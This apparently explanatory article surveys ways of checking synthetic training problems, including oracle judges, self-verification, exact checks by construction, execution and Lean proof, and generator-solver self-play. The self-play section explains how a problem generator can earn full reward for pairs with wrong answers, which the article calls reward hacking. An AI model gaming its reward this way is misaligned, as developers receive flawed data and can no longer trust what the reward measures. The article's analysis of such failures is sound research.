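A model's ability to solve problems did not reliably predict its ability to judge them. Qwen2.5-72B correctly judged 72.3% of the easier questions and 73.8% of the harder ones, while the version with extra mathematical training scored 68.0% and 68.9%. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview did far worse, at 57.8% and 55.5%. Formatting explains part of that, since a program could not extract a verdict from 38.2% of its responses to the easier questions. The team doesn't claim to know the cause, but suggests that training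 a model to produce long solutions may not teach it to give short verdicts.

A stronger model can also repair flawed questions. In the same study, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o corrected over 90% of questions with faulty wording, but only 53–56% of contradictory questions and 49–52% of those with a missing condition. Naming the type of fault in the prompt raised the success rates for the latter two types by 2 to 5 percentage points. Because many repairs fail, training on repaired questions without checking them again would be risky.

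### An oracle that holds the documents

Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026), in *S3-R1*, use extra information instead of a stronger judge. Their solver is a small model that learns to search a collection of documents to answer questions. The team finds 10,000 existing questions that the solver answers badly or inconsistently. For each one, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the documents the question is based on and writes a different question that requires several of those documents.

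The same Gemini model answers each new question twice, first with the correct documents and then with only the 40 documents that a simple keyword search ranks highest, many of them irrelevant. The system keeps the question if the two answers share enough words.

Suppose a question asks in which year "the company" opened its second factory. With the source document, the model can read the year. The keyword search has no company name to look for, so it probably returns the wrong documents and the answers differ. The comparison therefore removes questions that make sense only with the source document. It also deliberately removes valid questions whose evidence is too hard to find, because the solver has to use the same kind of search and sees only five documents at a time.

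Word overlap is a loose test of whether two answers match. "King George V" and "King George VI" are different people, but the names share two of their three words and so score 0.67. The prompt also tells the model to reply "Answer not found in documents" if it can't answer. Two such replies match perfectly, so the comparison needs a separate rule to exclude them. Two matching answers can also both be wrong, since Gemini can misread a document the same way both times.

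Training on these questions along with the originals raised the solver's rate of exactly correct answers from 31.7% to 34.5% on the benchmark it had trained on, and from 35.8% to 45.5% on CofCA, one of three benchmarks it had not trained on. A run with unverified questions did worse than one with verified questions. The solver made no progress when trained on synthetic questions alone, which suggests that it still needed the originals. Goel and colleagues also cite this run as support for verification, but that seems to be a mistake, because its questions had passed verification.

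### A model that checks its own solutions

In the limiting case, the oracle is the solver itself, with no extra documents and no tools. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, test whether more computation and narrower questions are enough. They start from existing questions without using the answers, so the method checks solutions and takes the questions for granted. For each question, the model writes eight solutions and checks every one in three stages:

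1. **Cycle consistency.** The model sees only the solution and works out what question it answers. It then judges whether that question matches the original.
2. **Factuality.** The model looks for errors of fact and logic.
3. **Correctness.** The model judges whether the solution is correct.

Each stage runs five times, and a solution must pass every time. Since the first stage takes two calls to the model, checking one solution can take 20 calls, or 160 for all eight solutions. The model then trains on the accepted solutions by supervised fine-tuning.

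Requiring fifteen unanimous verdicts can reject many correct solutions. If a correct solution had an independent 95% chance of passing each check, it would pass all fifteen only 46% of the time. But with eight correct solutions to the same question, at least one would almost certainly pass. This fits the finding that strict checking worked best when the model wrote many solutions and could leave too little training data when it wrote few.

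The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on two recent mathematics contests:

| Model | AIME 2026 | HMMT |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.3% | 39.3% |
| Trained after a simple check for correctness | 64.7% | 43.7% |
| Trained after all three stages | 69.3% | 46.0% |

Both checks used five repetitions, so the form of the questions seems to matter as well as the number of verdicts. But the three stages involve more calls, so the comparison doesn't entirely separate the effect of narrower questions from that of extra computation. Filtering was essential in programming, where training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse. Gains were smaller for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which averaged 3.2 points more on the two contests and slightly less on Humanity's Last Exam.

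Repeating the judgment, like voting, removes only errors that vary between runs. If each of five independent verdicts has a 30% chance of accepting a wrong solution, all five will accept it about 0.2% of the time, but a judge with the same misconception as the solver may accept it every time. Lee and Liang acknowledge that training on wrongly accepted solutions can reinforce systematic mistakes and make the model more confident in them.

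### The argument for trusting an oracle

The argument for using an oracle as an answer key has three premises:

1. The oracle is usually right, even on the hardest problems that the generator writes.
2. When the oracle is wrong, it rarely repeats the generator's mistake.
3. When a question is flawed, the oracle notices instead of answering it.

If all three hold, a pair on which the oracle and the generator agree is very likely to be valid.

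### Accuracy on the hardest problems

The first premise is far more plausible now than when most of these pipelines appeared. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's October 2026 release of results on 372 open mathematical problems. OpenAI's model fully solved 63% and proved special cases of another 27%. For 42% of the problems, the release included a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. A model that can solve open problems should make few mistakes on generated contest problems.

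But the 372 problems came from about 4,000 that the model attempted. A pipeline that discarded everything its oracle couldn't solve would have thrown away the other 91%, even though an unsolved problem can be well-posed. Leech and colleagues also estimate, very roughly, that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computation. Generating tasks can cost as little as $50 per thousand, so few developers would spend $100 or more to check each one.

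A judge model can accept wrong answers when problems are too hard for it. In *UQ*, which used weaker models and whose validators inspired Lee and Liang's three stages, experts found that most of the accepted answers they could check were wrong.

On very hard problems, it is safer to use an oracle only to flag answers for rechecking. *Soohak*, the benchmark of research-level problems, compared each contributor's answer with answers from several models. If they differed, the contributor had to solve the problem again. Together with a manual review, this led to corrections in 87 submissions. An outside organisation later examined a random sample and flagged about 5% of it, including some problems that turned out to be fine. Generated problems have no human author to consult, but a pipeline can still send disagreements to a person or an exact check instead of accepting the oracle's answer.

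### Shared mistakes

Whether the oracle repeats the generator's errors matters as much as how accurate the oracle is. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 well-posed problems and gets 200 answers wrong, and an oracle that solves them again gets 100 wrong. If the errors are independent, both models are right on about 720 problems and both wrong on about 20. Even if they give the same wrong answer to all 20, only 2.7% of the 740 answers they agree on are wrong. But if all 100 of the oracle's errors repeat the generator's, the models agree on 900 answers, and 11% of those are wrong.

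The votes on ValiMath allow a rough test of whether judges err independently. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 137 of the 848 flawed questions, and the totals imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 166. If their errors had been independent, both would have accepted about 27 of the same questions (137 × 166 / 848), but they both accepted 95. By the same reasoning, a unanimous vote of five judges would have let through about two flawed questions, but it let through 54.

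These two models come from different companies, so choosing judges from different developers doesn't guarantee independent errors. Some flaws may be hard for any model to detect, and the human annotators may have mislabeled a few sound questions among the 95 as flawed. Either way, multiplying the judges' error rates together greatly underestimates how often both are wrong about the same question.

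This calculation concerns two judges, and a generator and its oracle could be more or less alike than those judges. They are probably most alike when one model does both jobs, as Gemini does for Goel and colleagues and Qwen3 does for Lee and Liang. Extra information or a narrower question may then expose some mistakes, but a misconception that affects the model in both roles will remain.

### Answering flawed questions

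The third premise is the weakest. *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,129 flawed problems made by slightly changing existing ones. In one original problem, Zaid earns $6,000, pays two-thirds in rent, donates a quarter of the rest and gives $700 to his daughter, which leaves $800. In the flawed version, he donates three-quarters of the rest. That leaves only $500 for the $700 gift, and a model that just follows the steps answers −$200.

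The team gave 19 models both versions. A response to a flawed problem earned 1 point if it identified the flaw and explained it properly, half a point if it did so partly or vaguely, and nothing otherwise. The last column counts only flawed versions of problems that the model could solve in their original form:

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Score on flawed versions | Score where it could solve the original |
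|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 89.4% | 0.267 | 0.276 |
| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 0.607 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.9% | 0.815 | 0.824 |
| Grok-3-Reasoning | 94.2% | 0.891 | 0.901 |

The last two columns are almost the same, so lack of mathematical ability explains little of the failure. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more of the original problems than GPT-4o but scored less than half as high on the flawed versions. The scores are somewhat uncertain because DeepSeek-V3 assigned them, and it scored only 0.594 on the same test.

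Reasoning models did best in Ma and colleagues' test, although they had no clear advantage in MathDebugger. The difference between the tasks may explain this. Ma and colleagues asked models to solve the problems, and a long attempt gives a model more chances to run into the flaw. In MathDebugger, models judge whether questions are sound and are also penalized for rejecting sound ones.

Prompting a model to be critical helps it handle flawed problems. When the prompt asked Qwen2.5-7B to solve the problems "with criticism", its score on a large subset of the flawed problems rose from 43.6% to 66.9%, while its accuracy on the originals fell only from 88.4% to 87.0%. Many models could also recognize an absurd phrase such as "there are 2.5 people" when shown it alone. These results support checking the question in a separate step, since a model may be able to recognize a flaw but not look for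 it while solving.

The flaws in research-level problems are harder to find. On the 99 ill-posed problems in *Soohak*, published in May 2026, the open model GLM-5 had the highest average score, 49.5%. GPT-5 scored 43.1%, Gemini 3 Pro 41.4%, Claude Opus 4.5 26.6% and Qwen3-235B 2.7%.

More computation raised gpt-oss-120b's score on the benchmark's hardest valid problems but not on the flawed ones. With more reasoning effort and a larger token limit, it solved 29.7% of those valid problems in at least one of three attempts, up from 18.5%. Its score on the flawed problems, by the same measure, fell from 60.6% to 55.6%, a difference of five problems that could be chance. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, so the absolute scores are probably out of date. It is an open question whether the newer models have improved as much at noticing flaws as at solving problems.

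A wrong verdict from the oracle does more damage than a failure to solve a problem. If the oracle can't solve a valid problem, the pipeline loses one training example. But if it answers a flawed problem by making the same unstated assumption as the generator, the pipeline accepts an invalid pair, and the stronger model's agreement makes that pair look valid.

### Does the oracle set a ceiling?

A common objection is that using a stronger model as an oracle limits the method to that model's ability. If the oracle supplies the answers, the solver can't get correct labels for problems the oracle can't solve. If the oracle only filters problems, it discards or misjudges the ones it can't solve, which are the ones a strong solver could learn the most from.

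The usual reply is that checking can be easier than solving. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that they work. An oracle can therefore check factors that it couldn't have found. Lee and Liang's results support this reply. Their model improved by training on solutions that it had both written and selected, so the selection must have contained something that the raw solutions lacked.

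Extra information can also let a solver score higher than the model that checked its training questions. After training, the 7-billion-parameter solver of Goel and colleagues answered 60.5% of CofCA questions correctly in at least one of eight attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote and checked the training questions, scored 57.3% when it searched step by step without being given the right documents. The solver was not limited by Gemini's score because Gemini had checked the training questions using documents of a kind that neither model is given in the test.

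The reply fails in at least three situations:

- **The answer carries no evidence.** The number of perfect-square divisors of 10! is 30, but nothing about the number 30 helps a checker confirm it. Without a worked solution, the oracle has to count the divisors itself, so checking is as hard as solving.
- **The check must rule out other answers.** In the erased-number problem without its starting number, substituting 37 confirms that it fits every condition. It doesn't reveal that 7, 21 and 40 fit as well. To establish that a problem is well-posed, the oracle has to consider every possible answer, which usually takes most of the work of solving it.
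- **The flaw lies in the whole and not in any one step.** MathDebugger includes a geometry question in which an angle is said to be 30° or 45°, although the other conditions fix it at a single value. The model o1 treated the two values as reasonable alternatives, checked that each step was consistent and accepted the question. Reading a solution line by line can miss a contradiction like this even if every line follows from the one before.

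## Checks by construction, execution and proof

A vote or a stronger model can repeat the generator's mistake. An exact check is a test by computation or proof whose result doesn't depend on a model's judgment, so it can catch mistakes that every available model makes. But each exact check covers only some of what makes a problem-solution pair valid, and works only for some kinds of problem.

### Choosing the answer first

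The simplest way to know an answer is to choose it before posing the problem. In calculus, for example, differentiating a function is routine, but recovering a function from its derivative (finding an antiderivative) can be very hard. A generator can therefore choose a function, differentiate it, and ask the solver for an antiderivative of the result.

Take $F(x) = x^2 \sin x$. The product rule gives

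$$F'(x) = 2x \sin x + x^2 \cos x$$

The problem is then to find an antiderivative of $2x \sin x + x^2 \cos x$, and the reference answer is $x^2 \sin x$. To check the pair, a program differentiates the answer and compares the result with the function in the problem. If the generator had left out the first term and asked for an antiderivative of $x^2 \cos x$, the derivative of the reference answer would have an extra $2x \sin x$, and the program would reject the pair.

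The same test can grade the solver's attempts. An answer of $x^2 \sin x + 5$ passes because the derivative of a constant is zero. Antiderivatives of the same function on an interval differ only by a constant, so correct answers can differ only in that constant and in how they are written.

In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) trained a small network on 40 million integrals made with this method, which they call backward generation. The alternative, forward generation, is to generate a random function and integrate it with a computer algebra program. Some functions, such as $e^{x^2}$, have no antiderivative in terms of the usual functions, and the program also fails on many that do. SymPy, a widely used open-source library, solved only 30% of the test problems that backward generation produced.

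Lai and colleagues apply the check to pairs from a language model, which writes both the function and its antiderivative. SymPy tests whether both are well-formed, differentiates the second and compares. One accepted problem was the integral of

$$\frac{\sin(\ln|x|) - \cos(\ln|x|)}{x^2}$$

It looks hard to integrate, but its antiderivative is just $-\sin(\ln|x|)/x$. Training on pairs that passed this check raised a solver's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on three sets of integrals. The check can discard a valid pair if it fails to detect that two differently written expressions are equal.

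Starting from the answer also affects which problems are generated. Lample and Charton's backward problems averaged about 70 symbols and their answers 21, while forward problems averaged 19 symbols and their answers 50. A simple function such as $x^5 \sin x$ has a long antiderivative that random generation is unlikely to produce. Allowed 50 candidate answers per problem, a network trained on backward problems solved 99.7% of new backward problems but only 27.5% of forward ones. Adding training problems built by integration by parts raised its score on forward problems to 56.1%.

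*The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions* (2024) later described the same weakness in more detail. It reports that Lample and Charton's methods produce many similar problems, and that when a backward problem contains a denominator, the denominator is almost always of degree two or higher. The collection can therefore be unrepresentative of its subject even if every pair has been checked perfectly.

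### Templates with computed answers

Word problems need a different construction, based on templates. A template is a problem with blanks for names and numbers, together with a short program that computes the answer from the values that fill them. *Training and Evaluating Language Models with Template-based Data Generation* (Zhang, 2024) used GPT-4 to write 7,473 templates for grade-school mathematics. These produced TemplateGSM, a collection of about 7.47 million problems, or 1,000 per template.

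Zhang counts a pair as verified if the program runs without errors and returns a result. This rules out arithmetic errors but not mismatches between the program and the text. In Zhang's own example, Emily has 15 apples, buys "3 times more apples" and gives away 5. The program has her buy 45 and returns 55, which is enough for the pair to count as verified whichever reading of the phrase is intended. The phrase could also mean that after buying she has three times as many as before, which leaves 40, or that she buys four times as many as she has, which leaves 70.

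Another of the printed templates asks for total sales over two months. It shows the second month's sales as a whole percentage of the first month's, but its program uses the unrounded figure. With first-month sales of 200 and a ratio of 0.125, the problem would show 12%, so its correct answer would be 224, but the reference answer would be 225. Zhang chooses numbers to satisfy each problem's constraints, which may exclude such cases, but running the program would not reveal them. A faulty template can also produce a thousand problems with the same error.

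### Reversing a solved problem

*ReverseMath* also fixes the answer in advance, by hiding a number in a solved problem and making that number the answer to a new one. For example, the solved problem might be to count the perfect-square divisors of 10!, of which there are 30. Hiding the 10 gives the new problem of finding *n* when *n*! has exactly 30 perfect-square divisors. The hidden value fits, but so does 11, because multiplying 10! by 11 adds one new prime factor and no new square divisors.

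The system relies on Gemini 3 Flash, which also writes the problems' wording, to detect such cases. A program could detect this one. The count never falls as *n* grows, and it is 12 for 9!, 30 for 10! and 11!, and 36 for 12!, so 10 and 11 are the only solutions.

The guarantee also depends on the original answer being correct, so reversal can extend an existing answer key but can't replace one. If the key had wrongly listed 60, the reversed problem would have no solution, because the count jumps from 36 at 13! to 72 at 14!.

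To test the value of reversed problems, the team trained each of four small models twice with GRPO, once on 1,000 GSM8K problems plus a reversed version of each, and once on the same 1,000 problems duplicated. Training with reversed problems gave the better score in 17 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Most differences were small. Qwen2.5-3B, for instance, scored 48.5% on MATH-500 with reversed problems and 46.2% with duplicates.

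### Absolute Zero: the program is the question

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids most difficulties with wording by asking about programs directly. One model both generates and solves the problems. To generate a problem, it writes a program *p* and an input *i*, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output *o* = *p*(*i*). The label comes from this run, so the model never has to supply it.

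Suppose the program squares its input, and the input is 3. The solver then faces one of three types of task:

| Task | What the solver sees | What it must find | How the interpreter marks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input 3 | The output | Compares the answer with 9 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 9 | An input | Runs the program on the proposed input and compares the result with 9 |
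| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | The program | Runs the proposed program and compares its outputs with the recorded ones, including pairs the solver hasn't seen |

The abduction task accepts either 3 or −3, because the interpreter checks whether the proposed input produces the required output, not whether it matches the original input. The same equation would be a faulty problem in *ReverseMath*, which accepts only the hidden number.

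Induction is less secure because different programs can fit the same examples. If the solver sees that 1 gives 1 and 2 gives 4, the program might square its input or multiply it by 3 and subtract 2, so an input of 3 would give either 9 or 7. The generator adds a description in words to settle such cases, but Zhao and colleagues place no constraints on the description. A misleading one could therefore cause a sensible solver to fail.

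A proposed program and input must pass three checks before they become a deduction or abduction task:

1. The program runs on the input without an error and returns something.
2. It doesn't use certain software packages, such as `sys` and `shutil`, that could harm the system running it.
3. It gives the same output when the interpreter runs it twice.

The third check is there because a program with random output has no fixed answer. Two runs catch only some of these programs. A simulated coin toss, for example, would give the same result in both runs half of the time.

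The system trained a coding model with 7 billion parameters without any human-written problems. The model's overall average on three programming and six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-curated problems scored 48.6. Larger models gained more, with an increase of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion.

The 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all its training tasks were about code. Training on a narrow range of checkable tasks can evidently help in subjects the checks don't cover. Several competitors still scored higher in mathematics, with the best averaging 45.8. The competitors started from different versions of the same base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of exact labels.

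### Writing the statement from the program

Most programming problems have an English statement that has to match the reference program. *Test-Time Self-Play* tries to ensure this by writing the final statement after the program. The generator first drafts a problem and a program that solves it. It then uses the program to write a clean statement, an example and a set of test inputs. An interpreter runs the program on these inputs to get the expected outputs. If the program has a bug, the new statement should describe what the program really does, so the pair can still be valid.

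The filter records why it rejects a generated problem:

| Type of fault | Rejection categories |
|---|---|
| Format | Invalid output, missing tags |
| Length | Problem too long, program too long, overall length limit reached |
| Execution | Timeout, runtime error |
| Tests | Too few test cases, duplicates, all cases identical |

Invalid output was the largest category of rejections, followed by timeouts and too few test cases. No category covers problem statements that misdescribe their programs. The fall in rejections during training is therefore evidence that the generator got better at producing runnable code in the right format, but not that its statements became more accurate.

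The method builds a separate set of practice problems for each target problem. Training on the accepted practice problems raised the share of correct programs by 35 percentage points on 28 contest problems, even though the method had no way to check answers to the targets. Almost all of this gain came from problems that the model already solved more than 10% of the time.

### Tests that a model writes

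In these systems the reference program determines the right output. Many pipelines instead start from a problem written in English and have a model write both a solution and the tests for it. Each test pairs an input with the output the model predicts for it, and the pipeline keeps the solution if it passes.

Passing such tests is weaker evidence of correctness. The expected outputs may be wrong, and the tests may miss the inputs on which a program fails. Suppose a problem asks for the second-largest number in a list, and the expected outputs are 2 for [3, 1, 2] and 4 for [4, 9]. One program sorts the list and takes the second number from the top. Another removes duplicates first. Both pass, but on [5, 5, 3] the first returns 5 and the second returns 3. These tests don't show which program is right, or that the problem is ambiguous.

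Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, had programmers review a model's tests for 300 generated Python problems. The programmers judged only 21% of the test sets correct and complete, and another 53.6% correct but incomplete. Results from the model's tests barely agreed with results from expert-checked tests (Cohen's kappa of 0.07). Of the solutions that failed the model's tests, 49% passed tests written by junior programmers, so filtering with the model's tests may have been discarding many good solutions.

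### Stricter and looser tests

The main experiments in the same study measure how the choice of tests affects a model trained on the surviving solutions. In most of them, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the problems, solutions and tests. In the standard setup, Gureja and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 of these solutions, plus 70,000 public programming examples and a small amount of other text. They repeated each run three times and averaged the results over six programming benchmarks.

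| Change | Effect on average score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Tests aimed at edge cases, instead of basic tests | +3 |
| Tests that at least one of several candidate solutions must fail, instead of edge-case tests | +1 |
| Two required tests instead of one | +3 |
| More than two required tests | Lower than with two |
| More hard problems and fewer easy ones | +6 |
| Solutions that pass instead of solutions that fail, for the same problems | +3 |

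Improving the tests helped more reliably than adding more of them. Requiring a solution to pass more tests disproportionately removed hard problems, probably because a model is more likely to get its tests or solution wrong when the problem is hard. The remaining data was easier, and the fifth row suggests how much harm that can do.

The team also varied the share of tests that a solution had to pass. For most programming languages, a threshold between 60% and 80% gave better results than 100%. The effect depended on the quality of the tests. On LBPP, a difficult benchmark, reducing the threshold from 100% to 70% lowered the score by half a point with basic tests but raised it by one point with edge-case tests. Thorough tests still exclude most of the bad solutions that weak tests let through at a lower threshold.

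Gureja and colleagues conclude that developers should calibrate their filters instead of abandoning them. Thorough tests with a moderate threshold keep more of the hard problems, and the last row of the table supports keeping some filter. The comparison in that row used about 41,000 problems, each with one solution that passed and one that failed. The passing solutions passed 85% of their tests on average and the failing ones 5%, so the comparison measures the difference between mostly right and almost entirely wrong code.

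The case for lenient filtering may not carry over to RLVR. All of these results come from supervised fine-tuning, where a nearly correct program still contains plenty of good code to imitate. In RLVR, the tests determine which attempts earn a reward, so a wrong test would penalize correct programs throughout training, and a lower threshold might reward programs that don't handle difficult cases.

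### What a formal proof establishes

A finite set of tests can't establish a claim about infinitely many cases. In *Synthetic Proofs with Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Obozov, Diskin and colleagues (2025) test generated conjectures on random inputs and acknowledge that a false one may pass. For example, the false claim that $n^2 + n + 41$ is prime for every whole number *n* would pass any test that drew only numbers below 40, because it first fails at 40, where the value is 41².

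A proof covers every case. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks the proof of a statement written in a formal language. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is true given Lean's axioms, whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

A formal statement can also assert that a problem has exactly one answer, which tests of a single answer can't do. For the erased-number problem, it has to make two claims:

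- There is a board that satisfies the conditions when the erased number is 7.
- On every board that satisfies the conditions, the erased number is 7.

Neither claim is enough alone. Without the words "beginning with 1", the first claim is still true, but the second is false because 21, 37 and 40 also fit. If the numbers begin with 2, no board satisfies the conditions, and the second claim is true only because there are no boards to check. A pipeline that proved only the second claim could then "prove" any answer.

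### Faulty translations

The kernel checks the formal statement, but the solver may train on the English problem, and a model has usually translated one into the other. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the danger with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a closed interval that includes both its endpoints is compact.) Lean accepts three versions as well-formed:

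- The first says that a nonempty compact set contains a point where the function is at least as large as everywhere else, which is the intended theorem.
- The second leaves out the word "nonempty". It is false, because an empty set contains no such point.
- The third says that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true, since each point can be paired with itself.

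The second version can't have a proof, so in training it would look like a very hard problem. The third has a one-line proof, which the kernel would accept even though the proof has nothing to do with the theorem. The second version is the closest to the English sentence, which doesn't mention that the set is nonempty because mathematicians take that for granted. A word-for-word translation is therefore not always faithful.

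In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often such errors occur. They gave several systems 227 statements from university textbooks and accepted a translation if Lean could read it and two language-model judges each rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. Their main system, GPT-5.2 with search tools and feedback from Lean, produced 198 translations Lean could read, but the judges accepted only 131. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 rejected translations were wrong, so at least 27% of the translations Lean could read didn't state what the textbook said.

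One of these errors came from a convention in Lean's mathematical library. According to the textbook, a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the translated conditions but doesn't contain the identity, so the translation is false.

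Feedback from Lean made this problem more common. When GPT-5.2 worked without tools, Lean could read 54 of its translations, and the judges rejected nine of those. With feedback alone, Lean could read 203, and the judges rejected 76. The number of good translations rose from 45 to 127, but the system also used the error messages to make bad translations readable.

Newer models seem to do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced readable translations for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements without any tools. GPT-5.2, as judge, rejected 54 of these translations, but two newer models reviewed the rejections and attributed only four to faulty translations. That count probably understates the errors, since nobody reviewed the accepted translations and one of the reviewers was Opus 5.5 itself. Both translating models may also have seen the textbooks in training. Still, a filter based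 on GPT-5.2 would now discard mostly good translations.

A translator can also hide a fault in the original text. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the system had corrected a student's small slip, such as a missing transpose that made two matrices impossible to multiply, so that Lean would accept the statement. A translator might similarly supply a condition missing from a generated problem. Lean would then verify the repaired version, while the solver would train on the faulty one.

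### What each check guarantees

In a valid pair, the problem has exactly one answer and the given answer is correct. The problem's wording must also match the function, program or Lean statement that the computer checks.

| Check | Answer | Only one answer | Wording matches | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiating an antiderivative | Guaranteed | Guaranteed, up to a constant | Little room for error | Integrals; building them backwards favors certain forms |
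| Template with a computed answer | Correct for the program | Not checked | Not checked | Problems that a short program can solve |
| Reversed problem | Fits if the original answer was right | A model decides | A model decides | Solved problems with a suitable number to hide |
| Running a program, as in deduction and abduction | Guaranteed for repeatable programs | Guaranteed in deduction, unnecessary in abduction | The program is the question | Questions about programs |
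| Statement written from a program | Correct for the program | Correct for the program | Not checked | Programming problems |
| Model-written tests | Weak evidence | Not checked | Not checked | Most programming problems |
| Lean proof | Guaranteed for the formal statement | Guaranteed if the statement includes it | Not checked | Mathematics that someone can state and prove in Lean |

Checks by construction, execution and proof give the strongest guarantees when the solver works on the formal object itself, such as an integral or a program. If the problem is written in ordinary English, a person or a model has to judge whether the wording matches the formal object.

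Coverage is also uneven within mathematics. Obozov and colleagues report that their generated problems are mostly algebra and number theory, and that geometry, analysis and combinatorics need their own generators and checks. A developer who wants problems from many subjects will therefore need exact checks for some subjects and a model's judgement for the rest.

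## Rewarding a model for writing hard problems

A pipeline with a fixed generator has to filter the problems that generator writes. Many systems now also train the generator, rewarding it for problems that are hard for the solver. Mistakes in checking then do more damage, because the generator learns to write more of the flawed problems that pass the check.

### Self-play between a generator and a solver

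In self-play, a model improves by competing against a copy of itself. For training problems, one copy acts as the generator and the other as the solver:

1. The generator writes problems, and the solver attempts each one several times.
2. The generator receives a reward that depends on how the solver did, and training makes well-rewarded problems more probable.
3. The solver trains on problems from the updated generator, and the cycle starts again.

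Rewarding a model for writing hard problems is attractive because the problems get harder as the solver improves. Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Search Self-play* with a model that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. When only the solver trained, it soon answered about 90% of the fixed generator's questions, and its average score on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 41.5% to 44.2%. When the generator trained too, the average reached 49.5%.

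The simplest reward for the generator is one minus the solver's pass rate. A problem that the solver gets right in seven of ten attempts earns 0.3, and one that it never gets right earns 1. But a problem can have a pass rate of zero without being hard. If the generator asks for the number of perfect-square divisors of 10! and gives 60 as the answer, a competent solver will correctly answer 30 every time. The solver never matches the reference answer, so the generator gets the full reward.

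Suppose GRPO compares this pair with three valid ones that have pass rates of 90%, 60% and 50%. The four rewards are 1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and the advantages are about +1.54, −1.23, −0.31 and 0, so training reinforces the pair with the wrong answer most strongly. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the developer wanted. It doesn't require any intent on the generator's part, because training reinforces whatever scored well.

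As a precaution, Absolute Zero gives no reward when every attempt fails. That would deal with the divisor problem as described, but if the solver made the generator's mistake in one of ten attempts, the pair would still earn a reward of 0.9.

### R-Zero's reward for divided answers

The system described by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, avoids this particular trap by taking its labels from the solver. It starts with two copies of one model and no existing problems. The solver makes ten attempts at each generated question, and the majority answer becomes the pseudo-label. If *p* is the agreement rate, the generator's reward is

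$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The reward is 1 when five of the ten attempts agree and 0 when all ten do. If all ten answers differ, *p* is 0.1 and the reward is only 0.2. The system also subtracts a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch, and gives no reward for output in the wrong format.

The formula is meant to favor problems that the solver gets right half the time. But *p* measures how often the solver's answers match its majority answer, which equals its accuracy only if the majority answer is correct.

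After the generator has trained for a few steps, it writes 8,000 questions. The solver attempts each ten times, and the system keeps a question if between three and seven attempts give the majority answer. The solver then trains on these questions with GRPO. Huang and colleagues expect the filter to improve quality as well as difficulty, because very low agreement is often a sign that a question is ambiguous or ill-posed, or that its label is unreliable.

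### A question with two readings

Some ambiguous questions produce low agreement among the solver's answers, but the ones this reward favors most do not. For example, a solver asked how many natural numbers are less than 10 might count 0 as a natural number in half of its attempts and otherwise make no mistakes. It would then answer 10 half the time and 9 the other half. An even split earns the top reward of 1, a 6–4 split 0.8, and a 7–3 split 0.6. On average, the question earns about 0.75, and it has an 89% chance of passing the filter.

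A valid problem that the solver gets right half the time, with wrong answers that are all different, also earns about 0.75 on average and has an 89% chance of passing. R-Zero cannot distinguish the two questions because it uses only the number of attempts that agree. If the ambiguous question passes, its label is the answer under whichever reading more attempts happened to use.

More possible answers don't necessarily help the filter remove a problem. Without the words "beginning with 1", the erased-number problem has four answers. If every attempt reaches one of these, at least three of the ten attempts must agree, so the lower limit can never remove the problem. If the four answers are equally likely, the problem passes the filter more than 99% of the time. A problem can fall below the limit only if the ten attempts produce at least five different answers.

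### Gains and falling label accuracy

R-Zero nevertheless improved all four models Huang and colleagues tested. In the main results table, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.57 to 49.93 after three iterations, though the abstract gives a slightly smaller gain of 6.49 points. Training on questions from an untrained generator raised the score to 45.01, so about two-thirds of the improvement in the table came from training the generator. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 48.64 to 53.72, and most of that improvement came from training on the untrained generator's questions.

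The filter seems to help, especially outside mathematics. In a separate comparison, removing it lowered the smaller model's mathematics average from 49.07 to 47.35 and its average on three general reasoning benchmarks from 31.15 to 26.69, close to the 26.34 it scored before training. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to ambiguous and ill-posed questions that the filter would have removed. But the filter also removes questions that are too easy, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

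They checked the labels twice, each time by comparing them with a stronger model's answers. These are the shares of labels that matched for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Auditor | Sample | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 200 questions per iteration | 79% | 69% | 63% | – |
| Gemini | 500 questions | 71.0% | 56.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |

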